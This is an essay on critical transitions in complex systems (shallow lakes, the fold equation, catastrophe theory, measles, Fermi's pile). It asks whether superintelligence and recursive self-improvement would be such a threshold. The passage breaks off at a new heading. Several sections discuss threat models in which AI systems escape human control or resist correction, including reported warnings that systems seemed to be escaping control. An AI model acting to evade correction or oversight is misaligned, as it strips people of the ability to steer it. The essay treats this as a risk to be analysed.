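# Critical thresholds in complex adaptive systems, and whether artificial superintelligence would be one

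## What a regime change is, and what is claimed about superintelligence

A regime shift is a system's move from one lasting pattern of behaviour to another. Ecologists use the term for lakes that turn from clear to murky, while climate scientists and mathematicians more often say "tipping points" or "critical transitions". *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions* (Kuehn, 2011) gives examples as varied as desertification, epileptic seizures and financial crises. In all these cases, pressure on the system can build for years with little visible effect, then a small further push changes a great deal, and removing the push may not bring the old pattern back.

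Some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers expect artificial intelligence to cause a regime change in human affairs. In the usual version, AI systems become good enough to improve AI, progress speeds up sharply, and people lose the ability to follow and steer events. The idea is decades old, but it now has supporters at the companies that build AI. By October 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, leaders and researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had spent a month warning publicly that their systems seemed to be escaping human control.

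### A lake that turns murky

A shallow lake surrounded by farms can stay clear for a long time, with plants covering its bed, even as rain washes in a little more fertiliser each year. Then the water suddenly turns green and cloudy, and the plants disappear. The lake stays cloudy even after the farmers cut back on fertiliser.

The lake's *state* is its condition at a given moment, including how much algae it holds, how many plants it has, and how far down light reaches. Its *outside conditions* are the things that affect the lake without being affected by it. The one that matters here is the supply of nutrients. How the lake responds to those nutrients depends on its feedbacks. A *feedback* is a loop in which a change in one part of a system alters other parts, which then alter the first part. *Balancing* feedback works against the original change. When algae multiply, the tiny animals that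 eat them (zooplankton) have more food, so they multiply too and graze the algae back down. *Reinforcing* feedback adds to the original change. Clear water lets in light, which lets plants grow, and the plants make the water clearer still.

*Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how plants keep a lake clear by holding down sediment, taking up nutrients, and sheltering zooplankton from fish. In a murky lake, feedback keeps the water murky. Too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Without plants, waves and foraging fish stir up the mud, which blocks more light, and fish eat the zooplankton until too few remain to control the algae.

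Clear and murky are therefore two regimes of the same lake. A *regime* is a pattern of behaviour that a system keeps to and returns to after small disturbances. For example, a clear lake clouded by a storm clears again a few days later. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, prefer "regime" to "stable state" because real populations always fluctuate, and would probably do so even under constant conditions. A *threshold* is the value of some condition at which a system's behaviour changes in kind and not only in amount. For the lake, it is the nutrient supply beyond which the plants can no longer keep the water clear.

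An approaching threshold can be very hard to see. Scheffer and Carpenter describe the Caribbean coral reefs, where extra nutrients favoured algae for years but plant-eating fish kept the algae short. Fishing thinned out the fish, and a sea urchin took over as the main grazer. Then a disease struck the urchins, and algae rapidly overgrew the reefs. Research teams had studied those reefs for decades, but nobody foresaw the change. The disease triggered the overgrowth, but it could do so only because fishing had already removed the other grazers.

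When a system shows *hysteresis*, undoing a change requires pushing conditions back further than the point at which the change occurred. A 2025 field study, *Integrating water depth to predict the threshold of collapse and recovery*, compared lake sites with and without underwater plants by how far down one can see, as a share of the water's depth. It estimates that the plants survive until that share falls to 0.06 but return only once it has risen to 0.53. Hysteresis makes reversal hard but not impossible. Scheffer reports that managers can often turn a murky lake clear again by temporarily removing some of its fish.

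Researchers dispute how many real lakes behave like this. A 2026 review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, still treats shallow lakes as the standard case. But Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States and found no sign of two regimes. They first simulated lakes with and without alternative regimes and found that, with two regimes, averaging over more years should separate the lakes into a clear group and a murky group. Instead, the real lakes drew together around a single line as the averages lengthened, and in five-year averages nutrients accounted for more than 80% of the variation in algae. An earlier review by Capon and colleagues (2015) covered 135 freshwater papers chosen because their titles or keywords mentioned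 sudden change. Even in these papers it found little evidence of true regime shifts, though some shallow lakes did seem to have switched.

So a convincing explanation based on feedback loops does not establish that a threshold exists, even in the textbook example. Applying the idea to AI is harder still, because there is only one case to study instead of 902.

### Changes that are not thresholds

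People often say "threshold" when they mean only that something changed fast. But a lake can turn murky overnight because a sewage pipe burst, and then a large cause has had a large effect, which no threshold is needed to explain. Scheffer and Carpenter make the same point about historical records, where a jump in the system may reflect a jump in the conditions. A change that does cross a threshold can also take a long time. The plant cover of the Sahara collapsed between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago, and even if that took a century, it was sudden compared with the slow drift in the Earth's orbit that drove it.

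A change can also be large without being a regime change. A lake that grows greener in proportion to the nutrients in it may end up unrecognisable without passing a point where it starts to behave differently.

Some thresholds are lines that people draw. A health authority may close a lake to swimmers when algae exceed a certain count, even though nothing special happens in the water at that count. "Human-level AI" could easily be a line of this sort. It is a critical threshold only if AI development, or people's control over it, works differently above that level.

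Some systems respond very steeply near a critical value but return along the same path when conditions recover, so they have a threshold but no hysteresis. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) shows that a system can also tip because conditions change faster than it can follow, even when no level of those conditions would tip it by itself.

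### Systems whose parts adapt

A *complex adaptive system* has many interacting parts that change their own behaviour in response to one another. Water in a kettle has a threshold at its boiling point, but it is not a complex adaptive system because its molecules do not learn. The term owes much to the computer scientist John Holland. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland (2006) counts economies, ecosystems and immune systems among the examples and lists four features they share: their parts act at the same time, respond according to the signals they receive, combine familiar routines to deal with new situations, and change with experience. In *Ecosystems and the Biosphere as Complex Adaptive Systems*, Levin (1998) asks how much of a system's character comes from its surroundings and how much from the interactions of its own parts, a question that applies well beyond ecology.

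AI research fits the description. When one company releases a better model, rivals work out how it did so, investors move money, governments reconsider their rules, and researchers change jobs. AI systems increasingly do part of the research.

This makes the lake an imperfect guide. Holland warns that the parts of such systems rarely settle into equilibrium and that any steady state is short-lived, because the parts keep developing new behaviour. A "regime" in a research field is therefore looser than one in a lake. It might be a steady rate of progress, or an arrangement in which people make the important decisions. The outside conditions also differ. Scheffer and Carpenter insist that the condition pushing a system towards its threshold should be external to it, or at least change much more slowly than the system does. Fertiliser on a field meets this requirement, but money and computer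 chips for AI meet it only in part, since investors supply them in response to AI progress. One can perhaps treat the stock of chips as fixed over a few months, but not over ten years.

### Superintelligence and self-improvement

Most later writers follow the definition of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998): an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people at almost everything, from making scientific discoveries to judging wisely and dealing with others. He excludes companies and the scientific community. They do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. Without this exclusion, one could say that superintelligence arrived centuries ago and the world carried on.

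Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* (2026) notes that there is no agreed technical threshold for superintelligence. For now, its "arrival" would depend on where people chose to set the threshold. Whether a regime change would occur near that point is a separate question.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to developing the next ones. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, compares it to a family tree in which people ask an AI to create a better AI, then ask that child to create its own child, and so on. He adds that each generation might also refine the definition of "better", so after a few generations the systems could differ a good deal from the one people started with.

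Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and states that none yet exists. AI already does part of this work. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, while people still made most of the decisions about what to work on. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a greater than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

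In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. When Claude writes code for the next Claude, the old model stays the same. The line of products improves, and that also depends on a company's staff, chips and data. The feedback loop runs through all of these, and the slowest can hold up the rest.

An *intelligence explosion* is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement alone does not guarantee an explosion. If each improvement were harder to make than the last, AI systems could keep improving AI for decades with slightly smaller gains each time.

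### A remark in an obituary

The oldest well-known version of the claim predates all these terms. After the computing pioneer John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote an account of his life, *John von Neumann* (1958). In it, Ulam recalls one of von Neumann's conversations, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam writes that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life as people knew it could not go on.

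In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving properly. Near an essential singularity, which is an extreme kind, the function comes close to every possible value no matter how near one gets to the point, so one cannot tell where it will end up by following it inwards. Ulam does not say how literally von Neumann meant the comparison.

Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence. It is Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann, concerns technology in general, and mentions neither thinking machines nor any loss of control over them. It also isn't much of a forecast. Ulam recalls that von Neumann thought another calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War, and was wrong.

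Alan Turing compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Salvaggio quotes this passage as the source of the term "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later called that prospect the "singularity".

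### Four claims in one

By now the claim that superintelligence would be a critical threshold bundles together four assertions:

1. AI progress becomes self-amplifying, so that improvements in AI bring about further improvements and the pace keeps rising.
2. The change is abrupt, much faster than the progress that came before it.
3. Human understanding fails: people can no longer follow or predict what AI systems do.
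4. People lose control for good. They can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that matter to their future, and they cannot win that ability back.

Any of these can be true without the others. Money in a savings account at two per cent interest earns interest on its interest for a lifetime, but the balance never jumps. AI progress could be like that if each round of improvement had to wait for something slow. Anthropic has already seen a small instance of this, when Claude produced more code and the people who review code became the bottleneck. Abrupt change can also happen without a feedback loop. Researchers with no AI help might find a training method that made their next model far better than the last, after which progress returned to its old pace.

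Understanding something is also different from being able to control it. Doctors gave patients aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and patients could stop taking it whenever they liked. People can also understand what is happening and still not stop it. Zittrain suspects that ways of reversing course might exist and that people would decline to use them, because cheap superintelligence would offer advances too valuable to give up. Strictly speaking, they would still have control, but after thirty years of never using it, that might be hard to distinguish from having lost it.

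Zittrain also raises a logical trap. A superintelligence would, by definition, be able to outwit people, so it seems to follow that they could not control it. Sceptics answer that this argument assumes its conclusion. They have a point, because a definition cannot show that anyone can build such a system or that it would resist correction. Each of those claims needs separate evidence.

The words "for good" make the fourth assertion stronger than a claim of hysteresis. Hysteresis makes a murky lake hard to restore, but the people restoring it work from outside the lake, whereas people who had lost control of AI would be inside the system they were trying to repair.

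Fast progress can also leave people in charge. In one future that Anthropic sketches, AI systems do most AI development while people set the research directions and judge the results. In another, AI systems build their successors entirely by themselves. Anthropic thinks these systems might help solve the problem of keeping AI safe, or small flaws might compound over generations until people lose control. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, likewise reports that crossing into self-improvement is not dangerous by itself, and that researchers fear it when it is combined with a lack of human control.

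Slow progress in AI would not rule out a regime change. Suppose that AI improves only modestly over the next forty years, while banks hand it their payments, airlines their routing, and armies parts of their command, each for sensible reasons. The staff who used to do the work retire, and nobody trains replacements. A government later wants to take some of the work back and finds that it can't without stopping the food supply. In this scenario, no AI has improved itself and no large change has happened in any single week.

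## How a system crosses a threshold

A system tips when it moves from one regime to another. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes three ways this can happen: outside conditions can pass a critical level, a random shock can knock the system out of its regime, or conditions can change too fast for the system to follow. Any of these is enough by itself, but they can also combine, as fishing and disease did on the Caribbean reefs.

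### Past a critical level

A short equation shows what happens at a critical level:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, a is an outside condition, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. x rises when the right-hand side is positive, falls when it is negative, and stays constant when it is zero. For a lake, x could be the murkiness of the water and a the supply of nutrients, both measured from a midpoint so that they can be negative.

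When a is 0, x can rest at −1, 0 or 1. The resting point at 0 is unstable. A nudge from 0 to 0.1 makes the right-hand side positive, so x keeps rising to 1. The resting points at −1 and 1 are stable. A nudge from −1 to −0.9, for instance, makes the right-hand side −0.17, so x falls back to −1. The system therefore has two regimes, with a boundary between them at 0.

The system starts in the lower state, and a rises slowly. x can rest only where x³ − x equals a. As x goes from −1 to 0, x³ − x rises from 0 to a peak of 0.385 at x = −0.58, then falls back to 0. The lower state and the boundary therefore move towards each other as a rises, and once a is above 0.385 neither exists.

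| a | Lower stable state | Boundary | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 |
| 0.40 | none | none | 1.16 |

Once the stable state at −0.58 disappears, x climbs to the only remaining one, at 1.15. A *bifurcation* is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states as some condition passes a particular value. Mathematicians call this one a fold because a stable state and a boundary meet and vanish together.

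Suppose a then decreases. As a passes 0.385, x stays near 1.15. At a = 0, x is 1, although it was −1 at the same value of a on the way up. The upper state disappears only when a falls below −0.385, and x then drops from 0.58 to −1.15. This is the simplest form of hysteresis. Two stable states coexist while a is between −0.385 and 0.385, so telling which one the system is in requires knowing its history as well as the value of a.

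Zeeman's *Catastrophe Theory* (1976) describes a toy made of cardboard and rubber bands that crosses a threshold. A cardboard disc turns on a pivot, and two rubber bands pull at a point near its edge. One band is fixed to a board, and the user moves the free end of the other. As the free end moves, the disc turns only a little for much of the way, then suddenly swings to the other side. When the user retraces the path, the disc swings back at a different point. The disc simply turns whichever way lowers the energy stored in the bands.

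Ritchie and colleagues list kelp forests as a natural example. They can turn into barrens, where sea urchins have eaten the kelp and mostly crusts of hard algae remain. The critical level is harder to establish here than in the toy, because nobody can move a coastline back and forth across that level to check.

Ritchie and colleagues explain that conditions can briefly exceed a critical level without tipping the system, provided that they return before the system has had time to respond. In the equation, suppose that x is at −0.58 and a rises to 0.40 and stays there. It then takes x about eleven units of time to get most of the way to the upper state, because it moves very slowly at first. During the first seven units, cutting a back to 0.30 would still return the system to its lower state. After that, x has passed −0.34, the boundary for a = 0.30, and the same cut would no longer bring it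 back.

### A shock that is large enough

A system can also tip while conditions are still below the critical level, if something pushes its state across the boundary. The table shows that at a = 0, x has to move by more than 1 to cross the boundary from the lower state. At a = 0.30, a push of 0.45 is enough, and at a = 0.38, a push of 0.11 is enough. The system therefore becomes easier to tip long before conditions reach the critical level.

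A system recovers more slowly from small pushes as it approaches the critical level, and most statistical warning signs rely on this slowing. Ashwin and colleagues caution that these signs need not work for shocks. A shock can tip a system whose stability has not changed, so there may be nothing to detect beforehand.

Random pushes may have caused the switches between warm and cold climates during the ice ages. In the 1970s the climate scientist Klaus Hasselmann proposed treating weather as random pushes on the slower parts of the climate, such as the oceans and ice sheets. Alfonso Sutera then added random pushes to a simple model of the Earth's temperature. Ashwin and colleagues report that the model switched between warm and cold about once every 100,000 years, which matches the average for the real climate.

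Random shocks can account for how often the climate switched, but perhaps not for the timing. The actual switches were fairly regular, and Sutera's analysis does not explain why random shocks would produce that regularity. The best-known rival explanation is that regular changes in the Earth's orbit drive the ice ages. In 2012, Ashwin and colleagues described the evidence for that theory as still controversial.

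### Conditions that change too fast

Ashwin and colleagues illustrate rate-induced tipping with the equation

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

where μ is a fixed positive number and λ is an outside condition that rises at a steady rate r. If λ holds still, x has a stable resting point at −λ − √μ and a boundary at −λ + √μ. Above the boundary, x runs away without limit, which in a real system would mean moving to some regime that the equation leaves out. A change in λ shifts the resting point and the boundary by the same amount, so they are always 2√μ apart. No level of λ brings the system any closer to tipping.

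To see what a steady rise does, write y for x + λ, which measures where x is in relation to its moving resting point. Since λ adds r to the speed of y, the equation becomes

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

Let μ be 1. When λ is constant, y rests at −1 and the boundary is at 1. When λ rises at a rate of 0.75, y settles at −0.5 instead, so the system follows its resting point with a constant lag. At a rate of 0.99, y settles at −0.1. But at 1.01 the right-hand side is y² + 0.01, which is positive for every value of y, so y never settles. It keeps rising, crosses the boundary and grows without limit.

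The system therefore tips exactly when r exceeds μ, whatever level λ has reached, provided that the system starts at or near its resting point and λ keeps rising for long enough. If a shock has already pushed the system more than halfway to the boundary, it tips at a lower rate. At a rate of 1.01, y takes about 29 units of time to go from −1 to the boundary, and the system recovers if λ stops rising before then. At a rate of 2, y takes less than two units.

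Something like this nearly happened to England's electricity supply after the 1990 World Cup semi-final. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the grid's managers had prepared for a surge in demand when the match ended, but had not planned for extra time and penalties. When the match did end, the speed of the surge was a bigger problem than its size, because it left the controllers too little time to react. The grid came close to tipping, but the lights stayed on, and Ritchie and colleagues say only that this was "arguably" a rate-induced effect.

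O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019), in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, study a less obvious case, in which good conditions arrive too quickly. They model plants and the animals that eat them, such as rabbits. The rabbits graze more as plants grow faster, but only while the plants are small. They avoid overgrown bushes, where predators may be hiding, and cannot graze plants that are too tall. If the plants' growth rate rises slowly, the rabbits multiply and keep the plants short. If it rises by the same amount too fast, the plants grow too tall for the rabbits to keep short. The rabbits then have less food they can use, so fewer survive to graze, and the plants grow even taller until the rabbits die out. A stable state with plenty of rabbits exists the whole time, but the population cannot reach it.

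A small difference in how fast conditions change can determine whether a system tips. Ashwin and colleagues found this in a simple climate model that they used to produce all three kinds of tipping. The model balances the sunlight that the Earth absorbs against the heat it gives off, and ice reflects some of the sunlight. The researchers changed the strength of the reflection between the same two sets of values at different speeds. With a rate setting of 0.18 per year, the temperature wobbled and returned to its stable value, but at 0.19 it never returned.

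Ritchie and colleagues show that reversing conditions too quickly to move away from a critical level can also tip some systems. Slower change gives a system more time to adapt, and slower advances in AI may likewise give institutions more time.

### Jumps, gradual changes and ways back

A system can cross a threshold without a jump. A plastic ruler pressed at both ends stays almost straight until the force reaches a critical value. Then it bows slightly to one side, and further as the force grows. The equation dx/dt = bx − x³ behaves like an ideal ruler, where x is the bend and b is the force minus its critical value. While b is negative, x rests at 0. When b is positive, 0 is no longer stable and x settles at √b or −√b. The bend is 0.1 at b = 0.01 and 0.2 at b = 0.04, so it grows continuously from zero. As the force eases, the ruler straightens along the same path, with no hysteresis.

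Changing one sign, to dx/dt = bx + x³, makes the transition abrupt. While b is negative, x = 0 is stable, and x returns to it unless pushed past a boundary on either side. The boundaries move toward 0 as b rises. When they meet at b = 0, no stable state remains nearby, so even the smallest disturbance sends x far away. Kuehn checks the standard types of bifurcation and counts the fold and this second equation as "critical transitions", but not the ruler, because his definition requires a sudden switch from slow to fast movement.

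Physicists use "critical" more broadly, to include changes that happen without a jump. Iron, for example, loses its magnetism continuously as it is heated toward a certain temperature. Epidemics can also behave this way. In the simplest models, an outbreak whose reproduction number is just above 1 infects only a small share of people. If someone calls superintelligence a critical point, we can't tell from the word alone whether to expect a jump.

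Ashwin and colleagues adopt a classification of bifurcations based on where the system ends up. After a "safe" bifurcation, the system stays close to its old state. After an "explosive" one, it ranges much more widely but keeps returning to the region around that state. After a "dangerous" one, its new behaviour is unrelated to its old behaviour.

A system that changes abruptly can still return to its earlier state. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek call tipping reversible if the system goes back to its original stable state in the long run. In a model of a power grid, Ritchie and colleagues let demand rise to the same peak and fall again at three speeds. At the slowest speed, the grid went into a blackout and did not recover. At the middle speed, the voltage dropped and then came back. At the fastest speed, demand fell back before the grid had reacted enough to cause any noticeable disruption.

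A system with hysteresis can return to its earlier state, but people may be unable to change conditions enough to make it do so. In the equation for the fold, returning to the lower state requires *a* to fall below −0.385. If people can only lower it to −0.2, the change is permanent in practice. This could be true of a lake whose mud keeps releasing old fertiliser after every farm has stopped using it. Extinction is more final, because once the last rabbit has died, improving the grass does not bring rabbits back, and someone has to reintroduce them from elsewhere.

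### How often thresholds turn up

Equations like these show that thresholds are possible, but not how often they occur. In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (2020), Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues looked for thresholds in 36 ecological meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. These covered 4,601 measurements of how ecosystems responded to pressures such as warming, fertiliser, fishing and the loss of species. Each recorded how strong the pressure was and how much something in the ecosystem changed, such as the total weight of its plants.

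The researchers ran three tests on each of 36 meta-analyses. They first tested whether the responses changed at all as the pressure grew, and in 23 they did. They then checked whether the responses became more widely spread at some level of pressure, as one would expect near a threshold, where some ecosystems have tipped and others have not. The spread changed significantly in eight meta-analyses, but only three of these fitted the pattern of a new kind of response beyond a threshold: mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and the respiration of microbes after fertilisation. Finally, the researchers tested whether the responses fell into two separate groups, as one would expect if there were two regimes, and found no such split in any of the 36.

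When Hillebrand and colleagues combined all the data, the spread increased only among the strongest 3.5% of pressures. They compare such strong pressures to a sledgehammer, which, like the burst sewage pipe, does damage whether or not there is a threshold.

The team also tested its methods on artificial data, some with thresholds built in. The methods worked well on clean data. With moderate random variation, however, the test for two groups missed thresholds that were there, and the test for spread lost much of its power. The result is therefore weak evidence that thresholds are rare and better evidence that people will struggle to locate them, the point Hillebrand and colleagues stress for environmental policy.

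Other ecologists replied that the evidence for thresholds comes from individual ecosystems, and that pooling data from many ecosystems hides it. If one meadow tips at two degrees of warming and another at four, the average across a hundred meadows may change gradually. They added that knowing a threshold exists can be useful even when nobody knows where it is. In an experiment with fishing communities in Colombia, learning that a threshold existed was enough to make people avoid it.

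Another problem is that the experiments rarely lasted longer than a few tens of generations of the organisms involved. *Special feature*, an overview of papers on long-term ecological records, responds to Hillebrand and colleagues with evidence from sediments, which contain repeated cases of ecosystems reorganising as their surroundings changed. These records cover enough time, but Scheffer and Carpenter's caution about historical jumps applies to them too.

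Hillebrand resists the idea of tipping points for a practical reason. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), he warns that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up, while their idea of a healthy ecosystem shifts as the damage grows.

### Catastrophe theory and its critics

Researchers have been too quick to see thresholds in human affairs before. In the 1960s and early 1970s the French mathematician René Thom studied systems that, like the cardboard disc, always move in a way that lowers some quantity, such as energy. He showed that if at most four outside conditions control such a system, its resting states can appear or vanish in only seven basic ways. Zeeman named the subject "catastrophe theory" and became its main promoter. In 1976 he suggested its most important uses might be in biology and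 the social sciences, where other mathematics had achieved little.

The form he used most, the cusp, adds a second condition b to the equation for the fold:

dx/dt = a + bx − x³

Two stable states exist only when 27a² is less than 4b³. When b is 1, a must therefore lie between −0.385 and 0.385. When b is 0.25, that range shrinks to about −0.05 to 0.05, and when b is zero or negative there are no jumps. The second condition, b, therefore determines whether changing the first, a, can cause an abrupt change.

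Zeeman applied this shape to a dog that is both angry and afraid. Bared teeth indicate its rage and flattened ears its fear. A dog that feels a good deal of both will probably attack or flee rather than do anything in between. According to the model, an attacking dog that grows steadily more frightened will suddenly turn and run. Zeeman extended the idea to human arguments, in which people eventually become either furious or tearful, and advised people to state their case and leave.

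Others soon found catastrophes in many fields. *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory* (Szpiro, 2006) mentions linguists who saw them in changes of pronunciation, historians who saw them in revolutions, and traffic engineers who saw them in traffic jams.

The mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler attacked this work in a series of papers. Their main example in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978) was a model of war by Zeeman and a colleague. They argued that such models are presented as explaining sudden changes but only restate that they happen. In their view, the assumptions were vague or far-fetched, the models made no real use of Thom's theorem, and simpler mathematics would have worked better.

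Zeeman starts from the observation that a dog that is both angry and frightened either attacks or flees, then uses the theory to draw a folded surface with those two outcomes, so his model assumes the jump it is meant to explain. With the rubber bands, by contrast, one can calculate from the physics where the disc will swing and then check. A graph of human control against AI capability would be open to the same objection as the dog model, since anyone can draw a fold in it.

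Quantifying a catastrophe theory model did not necessarily improve it. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) describes Zeeman's study of the 1972 riots at Gartree Prison in England. The study measured prisoners' "alienation" by adding up punishments and segregation, and their "tension" by adding up sickness, requests to see the governor and welfare visits. Critics called these measures arbitrary and the statistics improper, and Rosser thinks they were mostly right. He adds that many economic models lack the energy-like quantity that Thom's mathematics requires. Thom later accepted the main criticism of the models' practical value.

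The critics made mistakes too. *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* cites letters to *Nature* that pointed out many errors and misquotations in an earlier paper the critics had published there in 1977. Rosser also rejects their argument that a limited set of points can never confirm the overall shape of a surface, because that argument would rule out testing almost any model with curves.

Rosser thinks Zahler and Sussmann were most clearly wrong about the stock market. In 1974 Zeeman had modelled a market with two kinds of trader. Some buy shares that look cheap and sell those that look expensive, while others follow the trend, buying when prices rise and selling when they fall. With few trend-followers the market is stable, but with many it can crash. Zahler and Sussmann dismissed the model as unscientific because its trend-followers did not have "rational expectations", meaning they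 did not make the best possible use of what they knew. Many economists at the time would have agreed. But the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22% on 19 October 1987, and by the time Rosser wrote, models with both kinds of trader had become commonplace.

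## Chain reactions, contagion and systems that adapt

When one of Zeeman's trend-followers buys a share, the price rises a little, which may lead another trend-follower to buy. Measles and nuclear fission also spread this way, with each event causing more events of the same kind. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of further events each one causes. The process grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

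### The threshold at 1

Suppose that each person with some illness infects 0.9 others on average. One case then leads to 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81, and so on. The total, including the first case, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The sum is 10 at R = 0.9, 100 at R = 0.99 and 1,000 at R = 0.999, and it has no limit at R = 1.

When R is below 1, the illness persists only if cases keep arriving from outside. If travellers bring in 50 cases a year and R is 0.9, there will be about 500 cases a year. If the travellers stop coming, the illness disappears. Epidemiologists call such outbreaks "stuttering chains". *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* gives the example of smallpox in the 1960s and 1970s, when it was close to eradication.

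When R is above 1, cases can multiply with no further arrivals, although the first patient may still recover before infecting anyone. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the chance that an outbreak dies out as 1/Rⁿ, where n is the number of first cases. At R = 1.1, the chance is 91% for an outbreak that starts with one case and 39% for one that starts with ten.

R can pass through 1 without any visible change. After ten generations, a process with R = 0.999 has shrunk by 1% and a process with R = 1.001 has grown by 1%. After 10,000 generations, the first has almost vanished and the second has grown about 22,000-fold.

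Measles in the United States recently went through a change of this kind. Michaud's *Measles Elimination Status* (2025) reports that one case infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. If we take 15 as a middle value, R, the average number of people each case infects, is 0.75 when 95% of people are immune and 1.05 when 93% are. The share of kindergarten children with both vaccine doses fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to KSL's *Tracking measles cases in the United States* (2026). Between 2001 and 2011, half of all US outbreaks had six cases or fewer. CBS News' *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status* (2026) reports that the country recorded more than 5,400 cases in 2026 by November and lost the "eliminated" status it had held since 2000.

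The share of cases that come from abroad gives a rough estimate of R. If each imported case leads to 1/(1 − R) cases in total, imported cases make up 1 − R of all cases. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* uses this method to estimate an R of 0.79 for 2014 to 2016. In the United States, about 40% of cases came from abroad between 2001 and 2011, which implies an R of 0.6. Since early 2025 the share has been only 6% to 7%, according to HealthDay's *US on the Brink of Losing Measles-free Status, Study Warns* (2026). The method cannot give an R above 1, so researchers writing in *The Lancet* used daily case counts. CIDRAP's *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026) reports that they estimated R to be above 1 on 285 of 376 days.

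The country probably did not cross the threshold on any single day. In 2025–26, the share of kindergarten children who were vaccinated ranged from 75.2% in Idaho to 98.9% in West Virginia, so R could be well above 1 in one town and well below it in another.

### The first nuclear reactor

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus, escape, or be absorbed by some other material. A smaller share of neutrons escapes from a larger pile of uranium, so R rises as the pile grows. In the autumn of 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi built a pile in Chicago from layers of graphite bricks, many holding lumps of uranium.

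*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team tracked its approach to the threshold. Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself, and the pile multiplied them more and more as R neared 1. A detector foil near the centre registered 470 counts a minute at layer 36, 1,360 at layer 45 and 12,400 at layer 54. The team plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by this count, which would fall to zero at the threshold, and could predict from the plot that R would reach 1 at about layer 56. It stopped building at layer 57. The researchers who studied the Caribbean reefs had no such warning, nor did they have an equation for a reef or a way to build one a layer at a time.

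Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept R below 1 until the team was ready. On 2 December, according to the Nuclear Museum, Fermi had the last strip pulled out another 12 inches and told a colleague, "Now it will become self-sustaining." With all the cadmium out, R was about 1.0006, and putting any one strip back would have brought it below 1. The reaction's power doubled roughly every minute until it reached half a watt, when the safety rods dropped in and stopped it.

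At R = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. If each neutron took a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission, the reaction would double in just over a second. The pile was slower because a few neutrons emerge seconds after the nucleus splits. Nave's *Control Rods for Fission Reactors* gives an example in which 0.65% of neutrons arrive an average of 14 seconds late. This raises the average generation time from 0.001 to 0.092 seconds, so 1,155 generations take 106 seconds, roughly the doubling time Fermi saw.

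Physicists knew about these delayed neutrons before they built the pile. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, quotes a May 1942 report by three researchers. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons, switched off the source and counted the neutrons that still came out. About 1% of all the neutrons emitted were delayed by at least a hundredth of a second. The report concludes that this was enough to make the reaction easy to control, provided R stayed close to 1.

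That condition matters because delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them. In Nave's example R is 1.001, but the prompt neutrons alone have an R of 0.9945, so the chain would die out without the delayed ones. The reaction can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive, and it doubles in about 64 seconds. If R rises by less than one per cent, to 1.01, the prompt neutrons alone have an R of 1.0034 and can sustain the chain by themselves. The reaction then doubles in about 0.2 seconds, roughly 300 times faster.

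Whether people can control a chain reaction therefore depends on the time per generation as well as on R. In AI development, a generation is the time from one improvement to the next one it helps produce. Human review may lengthen that time, but only while developers require it.

### Turing's question

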